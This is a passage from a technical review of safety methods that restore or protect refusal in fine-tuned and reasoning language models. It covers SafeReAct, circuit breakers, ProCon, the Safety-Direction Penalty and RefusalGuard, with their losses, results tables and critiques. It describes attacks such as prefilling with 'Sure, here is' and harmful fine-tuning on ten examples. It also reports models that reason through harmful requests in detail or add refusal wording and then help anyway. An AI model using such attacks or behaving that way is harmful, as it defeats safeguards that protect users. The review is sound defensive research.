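Li and colleagues do not specify which rows of the two tables this formula compares, and the tables have different numbers of rows because the reminder adds tokens. Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so the reminder cannot change the hidden states of the request that precedes it, only those of its own tokens and the template tokens that follow. The reminder would therefore have no effect on training if the comparison covered just the request, but it could account for a good part of the target if the comparison included the template tokens.

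The retain loss compares hidden states on ordinary task examples $x_r$ with those of the original, unpruned model:

$$L_{\mathrm{retain}} = \sum_{l \in S} \big\lVert H_\theta^{(l)}(x_r) - H_{\mathrm{original}}^{(l)}(x_r) \big\rVert_F.$$

The balance between the losses shifts during training. At step $t$ of $T$, the total is

$$L = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big) L_{\mathrm{match}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_{\mathrm{retain}}.$$

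With the default settings, $\alpha = 10$ and $T = 300$, matching starts with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with a weight of 0. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Starting the retain loss at 0 does no harm because the model begins as an exact copy of the original. As matching changes the model's parameters, the retain loss begins to pull hidden states on ordinary tasks back toward their original values.

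Neither loss squares the distance. The gradient of a squared distance shrinks as the gap closes, but the gradient of a plain distance keeps the same length until the gap is gone. A layer with very large hidden states therefore doesn't dominate the sum merely because its gaps are large, and the matching gradient doesn't weaken late in training as the gaps get smaller.

For DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, $S$ consists of layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 out of 32. Li and colleagues train LoRA additions of rank 16 in batches of 16 examples, using the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, on one Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. The harmful prompts come from HarmBench, a public collection. For reasoning models, the ordinary examples come from LIMO, a set of about 1,000 problems with long worked solutions. For the medical model, they come from its own training data.

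The matching data contain no answers, but training on them still changes the model's answers. Layer 30 is close enough to the output that changing the hidden state at the last prompt token can change the first word the model generates, and every later token can draw on the prompt's hidden states through attention. The LoRA weights also apply to every token the model processes, including its own reasoning, although the matching loss does not measure their effect on that reasoning.

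### Circuit breakers

The schedule above comes from circuit breakers, an earlier method with the opposite approach. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, wanted to stop a model partway through a harmful answer, however an attacker had induced it to start. They recorded the original model's hidden states on harmful text and trained the model to move away from them. The main loss is

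$$L_{\mathrm{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(h_\theta, h_{\mathrm{original}})\big).$$

At the start, the new state is identical to the original, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. The loss falls to zero once the new state is perpendicular to the original, and it stays at zero if the new state turns further away. If the original state is $(3,4)$, the loss is zero at $(4,-3)$ and $(-4,3)$, which are perpendicular to it, and at $(-3,-4)$, which points the opposite way. A space of several thousand dimensions contains a vast number of such states, and most of them may not correspond to a refusal. A model with circuit breakers may therefore break off into incoherent text.

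SafeReAct instead sets one target for each prompt's hidden states. Zou and colleagues had mentioned the related idea of moving harmful states onto a refusal direction but left it for future work. Having a target gives the repaired model a sensible alternative to the harmful answer, but someone must first find a safe target.

Circuit breakers also differ in their training text. They need examples of harmful answers, and the loss covers both the request and the answer. If a model already refuses, Zou and colleagues drop the request from some examples and keep only the harmful answer, so that the loss applies to the hidden states that occur after refusal has failed. Their retain set contains ordinary conversations and XSTest, a set of prompts for testing exaggerated refusal. For Llama 3, they add extra refusals to it. Training applies the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and takes 150 steps,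 or about 20 minutes on one A100.

With no attack, this lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 12.4% to 1.2%. The average over plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, barely changed, but the model refused 6.2% of harmless requests from real users, up from 2.2%.

### Results on four reasoning models

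Li and colleagues compared SafeReAct with circuit breakers and with SafeChain, a dataset of about 50,000 harmful prompts with safe answers. DeepSeek's R1 generated the answers, which include long reasoning, and models are trained to reproduce them. The first three result columns below give harmful response rates according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The last two give accuracy on mathematics. OpenThinker is a reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other three are DeepSeek's distilled models.

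| Model | Method | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | XSTest | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 33% | 29% | 8% | 88% | 81% |
| | Circuit breakers | 2% | 5% | 16% | 85% | 79% |
| | SafeChain | 27% | 8% | 9% | 63% | 66% |
| | SafeReAct | 0% | 1% | 2% | 87% | 80% |
| Qwen 7B | None | 45% | 29% | 27% | 92% | 83% |
| | Circuit breakers | 47% | 40% | 12% | 92% | 82% |
| | SafeChain | 8% | 5% | 7% | 71% | 70% |
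| | SafeReAct | 1% | 0% | 5% | 91% | 81% |
| OpenThinker 7B | None | 43% | 28% | 19% | 93% | 78% |
| | Circuit breakers | 41% | 27% | 20% | 85% | 73% |
| | SafeChain | 9% | 8% | 10% | 79% | 69% |
| | SafeReAct | 0% | 0% | 4% | 91% | 76% |
| Qwen 14B | None | 23% | 21% | 8% | 94% | 85% |
| | Circuit breakers | 17% | 20% | 4% | 86% | 82% |
| | SafeChain | 7% | 7% | 5% | 81% | 75% |
| | SafeReAct | 0% | 1% | 2% | 94% | 84% |

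SafeReAct has the lowest harmful response rate in every column, and no maths score falls by more than two points. The improvement over the untreated models is too large and consistent to be due to chance in sampling. It is harder to judge how much better SafeReAct is than the other methods, because the comparison favours it in several ways.

Circuit breakers worked well against harmful requests on the Llama model but hardly at all on the Qwen-based models. Li and colleagues suggest that the Llama model's answers resemble the harmful answers in the circuit-breaker dataset, while the Qwen models write in a different style. This is plausible because circuit breakers reroute the hidden states of harmful answers, so they need examples close to what the model would write. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation by generating harmful answers from the Qwen models. They also applied circuit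 breakers at SafeReAct's layers, whereas Zou and colleagues had used two layers and tuned their settings on a separate validation set. The poor results may therefore be due more to the data and settings than to the approach of pushing states away from harm.

SafeChain reduced harmful answers in all four models but lowered GSM8K scores by 13 to 25 points. Li and colleagues again blame the drop on a mismatch, this time between R1's safe answers and the smaller models' own way of writing. *Beyond SFT* (2025) is consistent with part of this explanation. It trained models on three safety datasets with written reasoning, including SafeChain, and concluded that such training can harm reasoning, depending on the quality and consistency of the data.

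*ThinkSafe* (2026) tested training a model on refusals it had written itself. On the same prompts, this gave an average harmful response rate of 4.5%, compared with 11.5% for SafePath, which teaches the model to open its reasoning with a fixed safety phrase. Training on self-written refusals also preserved reasoning. However, a fixed phrase differs from a full answer written by another model, so the result supports the general idea but doesn't explain SafeChain's losses. It also suggests a competing method that Li and colleagues left out. If a reasoning model can write good refusals in its own style, ordinary training on that text might work as well as matching hidden states.

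### How much reasoning ability survives

Li and colleagues varied $\alpha$ to see how sensitive the method is to it:

| Model and measure | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 5$ | $\alpha = 10$ | $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, accuracy on GSM8K | 84% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Qwen 7B, accuracy on GSM8K | 88% | 86% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 8B, harmful answers on JailbreakBench | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
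| Qwen 7B, harmful answers on JailbreakBench | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

They conclude that safety is stable while reasoning depends on $\alpha$, and advise users to choose $\alpha$ by measuring ability on an evaluation set. The formula for the total loss suggests another interpretation, because $\alpha$ multiplies both losses and so doesn't change the balance between them. It only scales the total loss, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels that scaling by dividing each update by the recent size of the gradients. Unless another part of the code depends on the size of the loss, the runs with the four settings of $\alpha$ are nearly repeats of the same experiment.

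In that case, the differences between settings mostly reflect chance in training and in the answers, which Li and colleagues sampled at random instead of always taking the most likely token. The default value of 10 happens to have the best GSM8K score for both models, and the main table uses those scores. Averaged over the four settings, accuracy is 85.8% for the Llama model and 88.0% for the Qwen model. SafeReAct would then lower accuracy by about 2 points for Llama and 4 for Qwen, instead of the 1 point in the main table. These losses are still much smaller than SafeChain's, which are 25 and 21 points.

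Changing the weight of one loss while holding the other fixed would test the trade-off. A stronger retain loss might preserve those points without reducing safety, or safety might prove less stable than it appears here.

Li and colleagues did not repeat their main runs, citing the time and computing resources needed. But a run of 300 steps on one processor takes little computing by the standards of the field, which is one of the method's main attractions. Chua and colleagues, by contrast, repeated training with their own method using three random seeds and found that its main advantages held across all three.

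### Other models and harmless prompts

SafeReAct also worked on models other than reasoning models. On Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical, a model further trained on biomedicine, it cut the harmful response rate on JailbreakBench from 66% to 6%. Among the repairs Li and colleagues report, this one started from the highest harmful response rate and left the highest. The model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 77% to 74%. For a financial model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmful response rate fell from 47% to 3% on JailbreakBench and from 16% to 2% on AdvBench.

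Two larger reasoning models improved about as much as the small ones. The rate fell from 23% to 2% in Alibaba's QwQ-32B and from 27% to 3% in DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model. But Li and colleagues do not report task performance after the repair for either of these models or for the financial model, so the evidence that the repair preserves ability comes from five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

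A repair of this kind could easily make a model too cautious. The matching loss trains only on harmful prompts, and the retain set for reasoning models contains worked problems but no harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process. Li and colleagues tested four models on the harmless part of XSTest and found refusal rates of 2% to 3% before the repair and 3% to 4% after it. That part has 250 prompts, according to *Imprint Reader* (2026), so each model refused at most five more prompts after the repair.

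The check looked for stock refusal phrases, so it can miss refusals worded differently and answers that are vague and useless. This is a concern for reasoning models, which tend to explain themselves at length. Still, the low refusal rates are evidence that the models did not simply learn to answer anything suspicious with a standard refusal.

### Which part of the method does the work?

Li and colleagues see SafeReAct's success as support for their theory that reasoning training masks a model's safety mechanisms. Wang (2025) summarized the theory in a talk, *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*: "post-training does not erase safety, it masks it". According to this theory, pruning uncovers the hidden mechanism and matching reactivates it in the full model.

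But the target combines pruning with a reminder at the end of the prompt, and the experiments never separate the two. A simple test would train the same model on four targets: the pruned copy with and without the reminder, and the unpruned model with and without it. The unpruned model without the reminder would serve as a control, since training on it would change nothing. If the unpruned model with the reminder worked as well as the full method, pruning would be unnecessary, and the method's success would not be evidence for or against masking.

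That outcome is quite possible, because other researchers have found that prompts alone strongly affect reasoning models. *R1-Act* (2025) reports that a prompt meant to bring out a model's safety knowledge substantially reduces unsafe behaviour. *Self-Guard* (2026) found that a safety prompt moves hidden states in a consistent direction, and turned that movement into a vector which it adds while the model runs. A model trained to reproduce the same movement without the prompt might refuse just as well. In Li and colleagues' prompting test, a reminder lowered harmful response rates on JailbreakBench only modestly, so a reminder probably isn't enough to produce a target as safe as theirs, though it could contribute.

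Even a clear result in favour of pruning would not prove the masking theory, because SafeReAct would be expected to work whether the model was recovering its old refusals or learning new ones. It trains for 300 steps on harmful prompts, towards hidden states that lead to refusal, and Zhang and colleagues' test with a fixed refusal showed that a few hundred steps are enough to teach a model new refusals. Li and colleagues found that hidden states grew more similar to those of the pruned copy during training, while harmful answers became rarer. This confirms that the loss works as intended, but the same result would be expected under either explanation.

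OpenThinker comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the financial model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both starting models had safety training, so each could have served directly as the reference. Training one copy of OpenThinker towards its own pruned version and another towards the earlier Qwen model would show whether the pruned version is as good a reference. The published results do not help a developer who has kept the earlier checkpoint choose between the two.

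### Overlap between training and test prompts

SafeReAct's tests are not fully separate from the data used to build it. The pruning step used AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The harmful prompts used for matching are also linked to the tests, because HarmBench, JailbreakBench and AdvBench share earlier sources.

*HarmBench* (2024) contains 400 harmful text requests, of which 200 follow the pattern of AdvBench and of a collection from a 2023 contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 requests, of which 27 come from the contest collection that HarmBench later absorbed, 18 come from AdvBench, and 55 are original. Up to 27 of the 100 test prompts may therefore also be in SafeReAct's training data, and another 18 may have influenced the pruning. The exact overlap is unknown because Li and colleagues do not list the HarmBench prompts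 they used. Training on 300 batches of 16 would repeat a set of 400 prompts 12 times, which is ample for a model to learn individual prompts.

The overlap in training data cannot explain the whole effect. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 45 of the 100 JailbreakBench prompts before the repair and to one afterwards. Even if all 27 suspect prompts were among those 45, at least 17 of the other 18 became safe. The rate of harmful answers on XSTest, which played no part in training or pruning, also fell in all four models, from 27% to 5% in this one. The near-zero rates on JailbreakBench and AdvBench are probably slightly too low, and the 2% to 5% on XSTest is a better guide to how the repaired models handle unfamiliar requests.

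Familiarity with the test prompts matters more when comparing SafeReAct with other methods. SafeReAct's training used short, direct requests much like those in the tests, while SafeChain's prompts come from a different collection, WildJailbreak. To keep training and test data separate, Zou and colleagues removed from the circuit-breaker data any example worded too much like a standard HarmBench request. A fair comparison would train all three methods on the same harmful prompts.

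Checking for overlap between training and test prompts takes little work and sometimes finds a lot. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared its safety training data with its tests and found 2 of AdvBench's 520 prompts in both, along with 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, 185 of them exact copies. It then reported BeaverTails results without the repeated prompts. *REACT* (2026), an unrelated method that edits hidden states while a model runs, tested the same DeepSeek models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 273 of the 313 prompts in one collection, leaving out the 40 used in development. A first step for SafeReAct would be to report results on the 55 original JailbreakBench prompts separately.

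### Attacks, retraining and replication

Despite the benchmark's name, Li and colleagues report no results with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or surround a request to get past refusal. They test how models respond to plainly stated harmful requests. Chao and colleagues advise testing defences with adaptive attacks, designed against the specific defence, because attacks prepared on an unprotected model give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

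SafeReAct's design raises the most concern about prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of the answer, such as "Sure, here is", and lets the model continue. In Zou and colleagues' tests on the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prefilling raised the success rate of harmful requests from 12.4% to 84.9%, and circuit breakers reduced it to 3.3%. Circuit breakers train on the hidden states of harmful answers, so they can act after an answer has begun. SafeReAct's matching loss applies only to prompts, so it does not directly constrain the hidden states of an answer in progress. The changed prompt states might still make the model return to a refusal, but this would need to be tested.

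Reasoning models have a similar weak point in ordinary use, because they write a long chain of reasoning before the answer and can work through a harmful request in detail there before declining to answer it. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that RECAP, another safety method, mostly improved the final answer and left the reasoning largely unsafe. In *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter R1 model trained with the SafeKey method still produced unsafe reasoning in 24.8% of cases. Li and colleagues report one harmful response rate per benchmark, without separating the reasoning from the answer. If it covers only the answers, a low rate would overstate the protection where users can read the reasoning.

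It is also unknown whether the repair survives further training, since Li and colleagues did not test this with either harmless or harmful data. A hospital might restore refusal in a medical model with SafeReAct and later tune the model on new records. The repair is a small LoRA addition that took 300 steps to learn, so a similar amount of new training might undo it.

Li and colleagues presented SafeReAct at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2025, and no independent replication seems to have appeared in the year since. Later papers on similar problems have used other methods as baselines. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026), which also uses hidden states to make reasoning models safer, has six baselines, including SafeChain and SafeKey but not SafeReAct. The baselines in *REACT* are two methods that steer hidden states at run time, and those of Chua and colleagues include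 circuit breakers. It is therefore unknown how SafeReAct would rank against these newer methods on the same models and prompts.

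## Penalising movement of hidden states during fine-tuning

SafeReAct repairs a model after its refusals have weakened. A developer who is about to fine-tune a model that still refuses can instead try to prevent the damage. The developer can freeze a copy of the model and add a penalty to the training loss whenever certain hidden states move away from the copy's. But a model also learns a task by changing its hidden states, so a useful penalty has to block the changes that weaken refusal and allow the others.

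### One direction on every answer token

Du and colleagues designed ProCon after finding that the refusal direction turns during fine-tuning, fastest in the first pass over the data. Before training, they extract a refusal direction $\hat r^{(l)}$ at each layer $l$ and record how far the hidden state of every answer token in the training data extends along it. The training loss is then

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \alpha \; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{l}\sum_{j} \Big| \hat r^{(l)\top} h_\theta^{(l,j)}(x) - \hat r^{(l)\top} h_0^{(l,j)}(x) \Big|,$$

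where $L_{\mathrm{task}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the answer, $j$ counts the answer's tokens, and $h_0$ is the hidden state before training. In this basic version, the penalty needs harmful prompts only to find the direction. Everything else comes from the task data.

The number $\alpha$ sets how much a movement must lower the task loss to be worthwhile. Suppose that moving one hidden state along the refusal direction would at first lower the task loss by $g$ per unit of distance, with smaller gains further on. The penalty adds $\alpha$ per unit to the total loss. If $g$ is below $\alpha$, the total loss is lowest with no movement. If $g$ is above $\alpha$, the state moves until another unit would lower the task loss by no more than $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ therefore blocks mainly the movements that contribute little to the task, while a large one also blocks useful ones. Real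 training is more complicated because all these movements depend on the same weights, but the experiments fit this account. With $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2, the models generally kept their task gains and became moderately safer. With $\alpha$ at 1 or 2, they became safer still but learned less of the task.

To escape this trade-off, Du and colleagues apply the penalty only at the start of training. They set $\alpha$ to 1 or 2 for a few passes, when the direction would otherwise turn most sharply, and then train for ten passes without the penalty. The model learns most of the task after this warm-up. They also add 1,000 safety-oriented examples to the training data. They argue that ordinary instructions all lie on one side of the refusal direction, so a penalty computed on them alone gives a weak signal. A simpler explanation for any benefit is that the added examples teach refusal directly.

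The table gives the average attack success rate over six sets of attacks, followed by accuracy on 500 reasoning questions. SWAT, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, first trains the parts of the network whose changes harm safety least.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.1%, 41.6% | 5.7%, 73.6% | 18.9%, 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2%, 66.0% | 71.3%, 76.6% | 69.1%, 75.0% |
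| SWAT | 27.8%, 66.8% | 31.4%, 76.4% | 55.9%, 75.4% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8%, 66.2% | 62.7%, 76.4% | 36.3%, 74.8% |
| Strong penalty in warm-up | 20.5%, 66.4% | 37.9%, 77.0% | 33.5%, 75.6% |
| Safety examples only | 35.3%, 66.8% | not reported | not reported |
| SWAT and safety examples | 24.8%, 67.2% | 11.0%, 76.8% | 20.9%, 76.2% |
| Light penalty and safety examples | 17.0%, 66.8% | 12.5%, 76.8% | 21.2%, 75.8% |
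| Warm-up and safety examples | 12.9%, 67.0% | 9.2%, 76.2% | 17.6%, 76.0% |

None of the variants visibly reduced how much the models learned. Their accuracy differed from that of ordinary fine-tuning by about one percentage point, which is small enough to be chance on a 500-question test.

On Llama 2, the penalty clearly contributes to safety. The warm-up alone worked better than the safety examples alone, and the two together worked better than either. On the other two models, it is hard to judge how much the penalty contributes because of the missing row. Adding safety examples to the light penalty cut attack success on Llama 3 from 62.7% to 12.5%, so the examples may account for most of the improvement there. SWAT with the same examples comes within four points of the full method on Llama 3 and Qwen2.

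The warm-up also needs tuning for each model. About four passes were enough for the Llama models, but Qwen2 needed around sixteen. Adding safety examples halved these numbers. Du and colleagues suspect that Qwen2 received less safety training before release, which would fit with attacks on it succeeding more often at the start. Extending ordinary fine-tuning to the same total length made the models less safe without improving their accuracy, so the extra training does not explain ProCon's advantage. Keeping a very light penalty after the warm-up changed attack success by between −3.2 and +2.7 points, with no consistent benefit.

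ProCon also helped when the training data contained some harmful examples. Du and colleagues added 100 examples of compliance with malicious requests to Llama 2's data, and ordinary fine-tuning then led to an attack success rate of 67.1%. Safety examples reduced it to 46.4%, the warm-up to 39.8%, and both together to 15.2%. The light penalty alone reduced it only to 56.0%. This is expected if $\alpha$ sets how strongly movement is penalised but doesn't prevent it, because compliance is now part of the task and moving away from refusal lowers the task loss.

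### Squared displacement in chosen layers

Zhu and colleagues apply a similar idea to reasoning training. Their Safety-Direction Penalty uses the displacement $d_\ell$ defined earlier, the distance that training has moved a hidden state along a direction from compliance towards refusal. The loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \gamma \, \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^{\,2},$$

where $M$ is a chosen set of layers, $|M|$ is the number of layers in it, and $\gamma$ is 0.5 in the main runs. To measure $d_\ell$, they run each training example through the model twice, with the LoRA additions switched on and off.

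Squaring makes the push back towards the starting point proportional to the distance moved, so the first small movement adds almost nothing to the penalty and each further one adds more. In ProCon, every unit of movement adds the same amount. Squaring also penalises movement both towards and away from refusal, which matters in the 3-billion-parameter model, where different layers moved in opposite directions.

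The penalty uses only the harmless reasoning examples from the training data. Zhu and colleagues argue that it also protects refusal on harmful prompts, because the LoRA additions are the same for every input. However, the effect of those additions depends on the input. Suppose they change a state's projection on the safety direction by $(0,5)\cdot x$, where $x$ is the input to the layer. For a reasoning example with $x=(1,0)$, the change is 0 and so is the penalty. For a harmful prompt with $x=(0,1)$, the change is 5. Protection can carry over only if the layer inputs for harmful prompts and reasoning examples have enough in common. In the 7-billion-parameter model they evidently did, since average displacement on harmful prompts in the penalised layers went from −7.08 to +0.05.

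The results below are for the layers that Zhu and colleagues finally chose, which were 19 to 32 in the smaller model and 15 to 19 in the larger. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and its scores here are averages over eight runs.

| Model | Harmful answers | SafetyBench | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
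| 3B, original | 10.0% | 69.1% | 29.7% | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 20.3% | 57.9% | 28.6% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 3B, with penalty | 10.0% | 69.6% | 25.9% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 7B, original | 13.3% | 79.5% | 33.3% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 25.3% | 76.5% | 35.7% | 10.8% | 7.5% |
| 7B, with penalty | 11.3% | 79.4% | 31.3% | 15.0% | 9.6% |

Both models returned to about their original harmful response rates. Ordinary fine-tuning had produced few reasoning benefits, so it is harder to tell whether the models kept them. With the penalty, the models scored 3.8 and 2.0 points lower on GPQA than before any training. The clearest gain, on AIME 2024 in the larger model, was between one and two problems out of 30. These tests show that the penalty did not badly damage reasoning, but they can't show that a model can learn to reason much better under it.

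The larger model became safer mainly by reasoning less. With the penalty, it wrote out its reasoning on only 18% of the harmful prompts, down from 60%, but 42% of those answers were harmful, about the same share as before. The penalty therefore did little for safety when the model reasoned at length. The smaller model instead wrote out its reasoning on every harmful prompt, up from 46%, and the harmful share of those answers fell from 42% to 10%.

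### Displacement in the layers outside the penalty

In the 3-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues first applied the penalty to layers 20 to 26, where fine-tuning had changed hidden states on harmful prompts much more than on harmless ones. The penalty kept average movement in each of these layers to 0.13 or less, but it lowered the harmful response rate only slightly, from 20.3% without a penalty to 18.7%.

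Their explanation is that the displacement persisted in later layers. Its average across layers 27 to 35 was −2.8 after ordinary fine-tuning and −3.0 with the penalty. They call this displacement compensation, meaning that when training suppresses movement in some layers, the model can still keep or increase it in others.

The structure of a transformer makes it easy for fine-tuning to weaken refusal despite the penalty. Each later layer has its own trainable additions, which can push the state away from refusal after it leaves the penalised layers. The penalised layers can also change the state at right angles to the safety direction without incurring a penalty, and later layers can turn that change into movement along the safety direction.

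A run with an even smaller set of layers supports the idea. When Zhu and colleagues penalised only layers 20 and 21, the average size of the displacement in layers 22 to 26 was 2.8 times as large as with no penalty. When they widened the set to layers 19 to 32, average displacement in layers 27 to 35 fell to +0.16 and the harmful response rate fell to 10.0%, the same as in the original model.

In the larger model, penalising layers 15 to 19 was enough, without a wider set. It also nearly eliminated movement in layers 20 to 24, where average displacement went from −15.9 to −0.09. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to the pattern of movement. In the larger model, all layers from 15 onward moved away from refusal, as if the later ones were passing on a shift that began earlier. In the smaller model, the later layers moved in mixed directions and much further than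 the first set, which suggests that their movement had separate causes.

In the larger model, widening the set to layers 15 to 23 raised harmful answers from 11.3% to 19.3%. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend including only layers where fine-tuning changes hidden states more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. Three of the four added layers fail this test. However, Zhu and colleagues did not apply the rule strictly, since they left layers 17, 18 and 33 to 35 of the smaller model out of the final set although these also pass it, some of them barely.

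Displacement compensation is a plausible danger for any penalty that covers only some layers, but the evidence that it caused this failure is weaker than it first appears. The average of −3.0 comes mostly from the last two layers, which Zhu and colleagues discount because all hidden states there are large. In layers 27 to 32, which they added to the penalised set, the first penalty had already cut the average size of the displacement from 2.53 to 1.11. Larger displacement also did not reliably lead to more harmful responses. The run with only two penalised layers had the largest displacement in the later layers, but its harmful response rate was 14.3%, lower than the 18.7% in the run with seven.

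Chance may also have had a large effect, because each setting was trained only once. With the final layer set and penalty weights $\gamma$ of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5, the harmful response rates were 7.7%, 10.3%, 18.0%, 10.0%, 9.3% and 13.3%. There is no trend, and the weakest penalty gave the safest model. Doubling $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.1 changed the rate by 7.7 points, almost as much as widening the layer set did. Differences in judging can't explain a change that large, because repeated judgements of the same answers varied by no more than 1.3 points.

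Another problem is that many of the smaller model's 300 answers to harmful prompts were loops, in which it repeated its reasoning until it refused or ran out of space. When Zhu and colleagues categorised the answers, all the loops counted as refusals, including those that contained some harmful content.

| Layers penalised | Harmful answers | Loops with harmful content | Other loops | Other refusals |
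|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–21 | 43 | 12 | 21 | 224 |
| 20–26 | 56 | 23 | 58 | 163 |
| 19–32 | 30 | 56 | 125 | 89 |

With the wider set, the model got stuck in a loop on 181 of the 300 prompts. Counting loops with harmful content as harmful answers gives totals of 86 for the wider set and 79 for the first, so widening brought no improvement by this count. Much of the apparent recovery in the 3-billion-parameter model comes from answers that never reached a conclusion. The judge read only the text after the reasoning, so the official rate is a fair measure where users can't see the reasoning, though even there a model that loops on harmful prompts is a poor substitute for one that refuses.

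### Refusal cones

A single direction may be too narrow a target if several directions contribute to refusal. Asif and Amiri therefore use a refusal cone. They extract a few perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_k$ from the safe model, each associated with refusal, and define the cone as all their combinations with no negative weights:

$$C = \Big\{ \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j b_j \; : \; a_j \ge 0 \Big\}.$$

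For the two directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane. Both $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ lie in the subspace that the directions span, but only $(2,1)$ lies in the cone.

Their method, RefusalGuard, does not change the model's weights. It builds on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes the model and learns small edits to its hidden states at chosen layers and tokens. An edit replaces $h$ with

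$$\tilde h = h + R^\top (W h + b - R h),$$

where $R$ and $W$ have only a few rows, so the edit can move $h$ in only a few directions. RefusalGuard adds a penalty on the part of each edit that lies in the subspace spanned by the cone:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell \in S} \operatorname{mean}\, \big\lVert BB^\top (\tilde h^{(\ell)} - h^{(\ell)}) \big\rVert^2 .$$

The columns of $B$ are the vectors $b_j$ for that layer, $S$ is the set of edited layers, and the mean covers the edited tokens in the training data.

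This loss does not depend on the shape of the cone. An edit from $(2,1)$ to $(2,-1)$ leaves the cone and an edit from $(2,1)$ to $(2,3)$ stays inside it, but the loss is 4 for both. In practice, RefusalGuard protects a subspace, and the cone is used mainly to find that subspace and to describe what fine-tuning does to it.

The penalty also compares each state with its value just before the edit, not with its value in the original model. If an edit at layer 8 moves a state at right angles to the subspace, the movement isn't penalised. The frozen layers that follow may turn it into movement inside the subspace by layer 12, which isn't penalised either, because the edit at layer 12 didn't cause it. Displacement could build up between edits, much as it might in the layers outside Zhu and colleagues' penalty. Comparing each state with that of the unedited model would penalise this movement too,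 but would require a second run through the model.

In the main test, a deliberate attack, Asif and Amiri fine-tuned safety-trained models on just ten harmful examples. They compared RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA, circuit breakers and RepBend, a method that pushes the hidden states of safe and unsafe text apart. The table below shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. DirectHarm4 is another collection of harmful prompts, and the "most harmful" column gives the share of AdvBench answers with a top harmfulness rating.

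| Method | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench | Most harmful | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5% | 69.0% | 75.0% | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 23.0% | 21.5% | 27.0% | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| RepBend | 12.0% | 10.5% | 14.5% | 28.0% | 70.5% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 21.0% | 67.0% |

RefusalGuard prevented nearly all the damage as measured by attack success, and it did about as well on two Gemma 2 models and two Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. But this is hard to reconcile with the "most harmful" column, where 21% of AdvBench answers have the top harmfulness rating even though 99% are counted as refusals. The discrepancy is larger on DirectHarm4, with 98% refusals and 33% top ratings. Attack success is exactly 100% minus the refusal rate in every row, so many answers may contain refusal wording and then help anyway. Asif and Amiri do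 not explain the discrepancy. Judged by the top ratings, RefusalGuard is still the best of the four methods, but it cuts severe harm on AdvBench by about two thirds instead of almost eliminating it.

RefusalGuard also has the lowest accuracy on school mathematics, nine points below LoRA. Ten harmful examples teach no useful task, so this test can't show whether a model can still learn one. Asif and Amiri tested that separately with harmless data. After training on GSM8K, Llama reached 81.0% accuracy with LoRA and 79.3% with RefusalGuard. Attack success on the three prompt sets was 34% to 39% with LoRA and 3.5% to 5% with RefusalGuard. Training on medical questions and on general instructions gave similar results, with accuracy losses of 1.7 and 2.3 points. These runs are closer to ordinary use, and the reduction in attack success looks worth the small loss of accuracy, although about a quarter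 of RefusalGuard's answers to harmful prompts again received top harmfulness ratings.

Comparing RefusalGuard with LoRA mixes two changes, since one edits hidden states and the other changes weights. A further experiment separates them by varying $\lambda$ with the same kind of edit:

| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 41% | 27% | 17% | 12% | 9% | 7% |
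| Task score | 78.1% | 77.9% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 76.4% | 74.9% |

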